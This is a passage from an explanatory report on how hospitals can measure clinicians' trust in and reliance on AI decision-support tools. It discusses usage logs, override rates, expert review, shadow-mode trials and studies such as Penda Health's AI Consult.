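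| The tool's errors, and whether they were real or planted | DECIDE-AI asks for significant errors; CONSORT-AI asks for an analysis of errors or a reason for not doing one |
| The tool's version and what each group saw | Both ask for the version and the output |
| How researchers recruited and trained the clinicians | DECIDE-AI asks for both |
| Changes from early to late cases | DECIDE-AI asks for learning curves |
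| The spread of results between clinicians | Neither has a specific item |

DECIDE-AI also has no item on clinicians' trust. Vasey and colleagues explain that the experts discussed one but left it out because there was no commonly accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI. A maker can therefore follow the guideline fully without reporting on trust, so a hospital that wants trust ratings for right and wrong advice has to ask for them.

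Following a checklist also doesn't make a study sound. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that 65 trials reported a median of 90% of what CONSORT-AI requires, although only ten reported using it. But many omitted the algorithm's version, so a hospital can't tell whether the results apply to the product on sale. The general CONSORT checklist has changed since CONSORT-AI appeared. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a summary of the new version, lists additional items on data sharing and conflicts of interest. Both matter when a maker pays for the test of its own claim, and shared data let other researchers check whether separate results for right and wrong advice support the headline result.

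## How can trust and reliance be measured once a tool is in daily use?

A hospital that has tested and bought the blood-thinner tool still needs to know how doctors use it on real patients. Most of the conditions that made the test informative are missing on the wards. Doctors rarely record what they would have decided without the advice, so a doctor who agrees with the tool may not have relied on it. They also choose when to consult it, and they have little time. The right answer may arrive weeks later, or only for some patients. If the tool calls a mole harmless and the doctor agrees, nobody takes the biopsy that could show whether both were wrong.

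Patient follow-up can fill part of this gap if it is funded. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a language-model tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and marks problems green, yellow or red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) relied on Penda's routine phone calls, which produced outcomes for fewer than four in ten visits. In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), research staff phoned patients and lost touch with only 90 of about 9,700. But treatment failed in only about 2% of patients, and a failed treatment doesn't establish that the clinician made a bad decision.

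### What usage logs record

The simplest measure is the consultation rate, the share of suitable patients for whom doctors open the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a prospective study of SHAKED, a language-model tool that doctors in a busy emergency department could use for four weeks. Adoption fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within shifts, the odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each hour worked. At that rate, a doctor who opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

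Use can fall without trust falling. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, so frequent errors probably didn't cause the decline. Yesil blames fatigue, which could explain the pattern within shifts but can't easily explain a decline over four weeks, unless the shifts also got longer or harder. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the tool was useful for. Doctors' odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

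Selective use also distorts other measures. Imagine that doctors accept 95% of the tool's advice on easy cases and 70% on hard ones. In January they consult it on 100 cases of each kind and accept 82.5% of its advice overall. By June they consult it only on the 100 hard cases, and overall acceptance drops to 70%, even though they accept advice on hard cases at the same rate as before. The hospital should report consultation and acceptance separately for each type of case.

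Even the rate of use depends on what counts as use. In *Use and acceptability of an asthma diagnosis clinical decision support system*, 75 of 94 clinicians (80%) opened the tool, but only 25 (27%) went on to calculate a patient's probability of asthma. A maker could report either percentage as the rate of use.

Logs of who opened an explanation are a weak measure of reliance, since a doctor may open an explanation without reading it. A low opening rate may also be sensible if most of the tool's recommendations are plainly right. Comparing opening rates for recommendations that later prove right and wrong is more informative. If doctors open the explanations for 40% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, they are directing their checks toward the recommendations that need them.

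Time spent is harder to interpret. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* cautions that its logged times show how long a view stayed open, not whether the physician was reading, writing or thinking. A doctor called away to another patient may leave a guideline open for ten minutes. Very short times are more informative, because two seconds is too short to read a page of unfamiliar text.

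Another problem with trust questionnaires on the wards is that people who have lost interest in a tool may not answer them. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, 29 physicians and medical students in Portugal used an AI assistant for five working days, and 16 completed the final evaluation. Their net promoter score, the percentage who would strongly recommend the tool minus the percentage who would not, was 81.2. This is consistent with 13 supporters and no critics among the 16. Counting the 13 participants who did not complete the evaluation as neutral would lower the score to 44.8, and counting them all as critics would lower it to zero.

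### Acceptance and override rates

Many systems log whether the clinician accepted or overrode the advice, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are relying on the tool appropriately. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a framework for scoring an AI's confidence cut overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, and treats this as evidence of better alignment between the AI and clinicians. Whether the drop was an improvement depends on how many of the newly accepted diagnoses were right.

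A 90% acceptance rate can come from good judgment or from automatic approval. In this example, three doctors each receive 100 recommendations and accept 90.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Doctor B | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Doctor C | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Doctor A catches every error. Doctor B approves nearly everything without looking, and overrides the tool ten times only because of stray clicks and out-of-stock drugs. Doctor C works on a ward where the tool is wrong twice as often, and catches only half of its errors.

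If independent experts reviewed the overrides, they would find that only one of Doctor B's ten was justified, while all of Doctor A's and Doctor C's were. To tell A and C apart, the experts would also have to review advice that the doctors accepted.

An override isn't necessarily a sign of vigilance or distrust. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a hospital-admission alert that appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens a patient's record, so dismissing it isn't evidence of trust or distrust. Clinicians can also be wrong to override. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, an experiment that recorded first opinions, clinicians who initially disagreed with the AI were right in 95.9% of cases when they then accepted its answer and 31.7% when they rejected it.

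Penda tracked a kind of override rate, the share of visits in which AI Consult's final check still rated at least one part of the note red. Korom and colleagues point out that a high rate could mean clinicians hadn't seen the alerts, hadn't read them or had deliberately disagreed. Penda coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their peers on this measure, and the rate fell from 35–40% to about 20%.

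Ranking people on a measure can change what it measures, because a clinician can clear a red alert by rewording the note. The improvement probably wasn't only rewording, since independent physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. But these physicians, like the tool, judged care from the notes. They found no diagnostic error in just over half of the visits where the diagnosis alert stayed red, so a hospital shouldn't aim for a rate of zero.

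### Reviewing accepted advice too

Because overrides are usually rare, a hospital might review all of them but only a sample of accepted advice, and then it has to weight the results. For example, doctors might accept 900 of 1,000 recommendations and override 100. Experts review all 100 overrides and a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations. They find that the advice was wrong in 70 of the overrides and five of the accepted recommendations.

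The five errors found in the sample of 100 accepted recommendations represent about 45 among all 900, so doctors caught about 70 of 115 errors, or 61%. Pooling the reviewed cases would overstate this share as 70 of 75, or 93%. With a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 78%.

The Kenyan trial included a rare review of both the advice clinicians followed and the advice they didn't. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of family physicians examine 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of their decisions justified.

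These percentages imply considerable under-reliance. Clinicians' decisions were unjustified in 71.6% of cases, but clinicians fully followed the alert or received doubtful advice in only 27.7%. Even if all the decisions in that 27.7% were unjustified, clinicians were wrong not to follow appropriate advice in full in at least 44% of cases. Counting partial adherence as acceptance would have given an acceptance rate of 76.8% and hidden most of this under-reliance.

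However, the same panel rated both the advice and the decisions, and a reviewer who approves of the advice may be more likely to fault a clinician who departs from it. Ideally, reviewers should decide what they would have done before they see the advice, and shouldn't know whether the clinician accepted it. Each case also needs more than one reviewer. When two physicians rated the same visit in Korom and colleagues' study, their agreement on whether there was an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

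### Recovering the missing comparison

Expert review can show that a doctor accepted wrong advice, but not whether the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. One remedy is for the software to select one case in 20 at random and prompt the doctor to enter a decision before it displays the advice. Random selection matters because doctors might otherwise volunteer only the cases they felt sure about.

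If a hospital with 10,000 consultations a year asked doctors for their own opinion before showing them the tool's advice in 5% of cases, it would collect 500 first opinions. If doctors disagree with the tool in 20% of those cases, and the tool is wrong in a quarter of the disagreements, the hospital gets 25 chances a year to see whether doctors resist wrong advice. That is enough for a rough check on the whole hospital, but not on any one doctor. Being asked may also make doctors think harder, so the hospital should compare their final decisions in these cases with those in the other 95%. Urgent cases may have to be exempt, in which case the results won't apply to them.

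Some tools record clinicians' first opinions without requiring them to enter those opinions separately. AI Consult responds to what the clinician has already written, so its logs can contain the note before and after the advice. Penda used such records to audit 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool, and found many in which clinicians hadn't acted on correct, usable feedback.

Another option is shadow mode, in which the tool logs its advice but doesn't show it. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the rest. A hospital with a similar arrangement might find that doctors who can't see the tool's wrong advice make the same mistake in 30% of cases, while doctors who can see it do so in 50%. The 20-point difference is a fair estimate of how much harm the wrong advice does.

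To study the effect of an explanation feature, the hospital can introduce it on different wards at different times, in random order. For example, acceptance of wrong advice might fall from 50% to 35% on wards that have just received source links, and from 50% to 45% over the same months on wards still waiting for them. The links would then account for about 10 points of the fall, and the other 5 might be due to a software update or clinicians' growing experience. A before-and-after comparison using only the wards with links would wrongly include all 15 points in the estimate of the links' effect.

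Staggering the rollout works only if nothing else changes when the feature is introduced. At Penda, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure rose to 12.7% after Penda had made the tool faster and begun its coaching, so the later benefit can't be attributed to the advice alone. Doctors also talk to one another, so colleagues without source links may hear about errors that the links exposed, which would hide part of the benefit. Introducing the feature to whole wards reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

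### Does experience correct trust by itself?

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* concludes that explanations matter most when clinicians first meet a tool, and less as they become familiar with its performance. This is plausible, but the study interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians once each, and none reported using AI-driven tools at work, so they were predicting how their trust would develop. If logs showed that doctors gradually stopped opening explanations, that would be consistent with the prediction, but also with growing complacency.

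*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from results that contradict an AI. The two online experiments included 223 people in total who said they were physicians. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

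The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
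| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Participants followed the labels and, on average, still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, following the labels also produced misleading evidence that the labels were correct. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A doctor who compared the two groups without allowing for treatment would conclude that the AI was right.

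That can't explain the second experiment, where treated and untreated patients recovered equally often. Participants saw many patients recover after treatment and saw relatively few untreated patients, which makes a useless drug look effective. In the first experiment, participants' ratings of the AI's reliability didn't predict how closely they followed its labels.

The setting was artificial, and participants had no medical history or knowledge of the disease to check the AI against. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable with so little information. Nobody told participants whether the AI had been validated. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students playing clinicians, warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias they adopted, although the general warning in Peters and Scharlau's study had little effect. The published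 treatment rates are also averages over all 60 patients, so they don't show whether participants followed the labels less towards the end.

In one respect, though, the experiments made learning easier than it is in a hospital, because every participant saw every outcome immediately. Doctors often never learn about the cases in which a tool failed to raise an alarm. *MDEF-AI* proposes the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating a tool's silence as reassurance, and argues that the resulting harm is hard to trace because the incident record shows only that a clinician missed something. No data support this hypothesis yet, but silence isn't proof of safety. At Penda, reviewers found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where AI Consult's last rating of the diagnosis was green.

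Clinicians can still learn from using a tool. Among Penda clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first verdict on any part of the note was red fell from 45% to 35%. It stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't see them. The first group had learned to avoid what the tool marks red, which often means better care, but this isn't the same as learning when the tool is wrong. Clinicians need the hospital to supply the missing feedback to learn that. The hospital could send them the results of its expert reviews each month, including wrong advice they accepted and problems the tool missed, and check whether they then accept less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.
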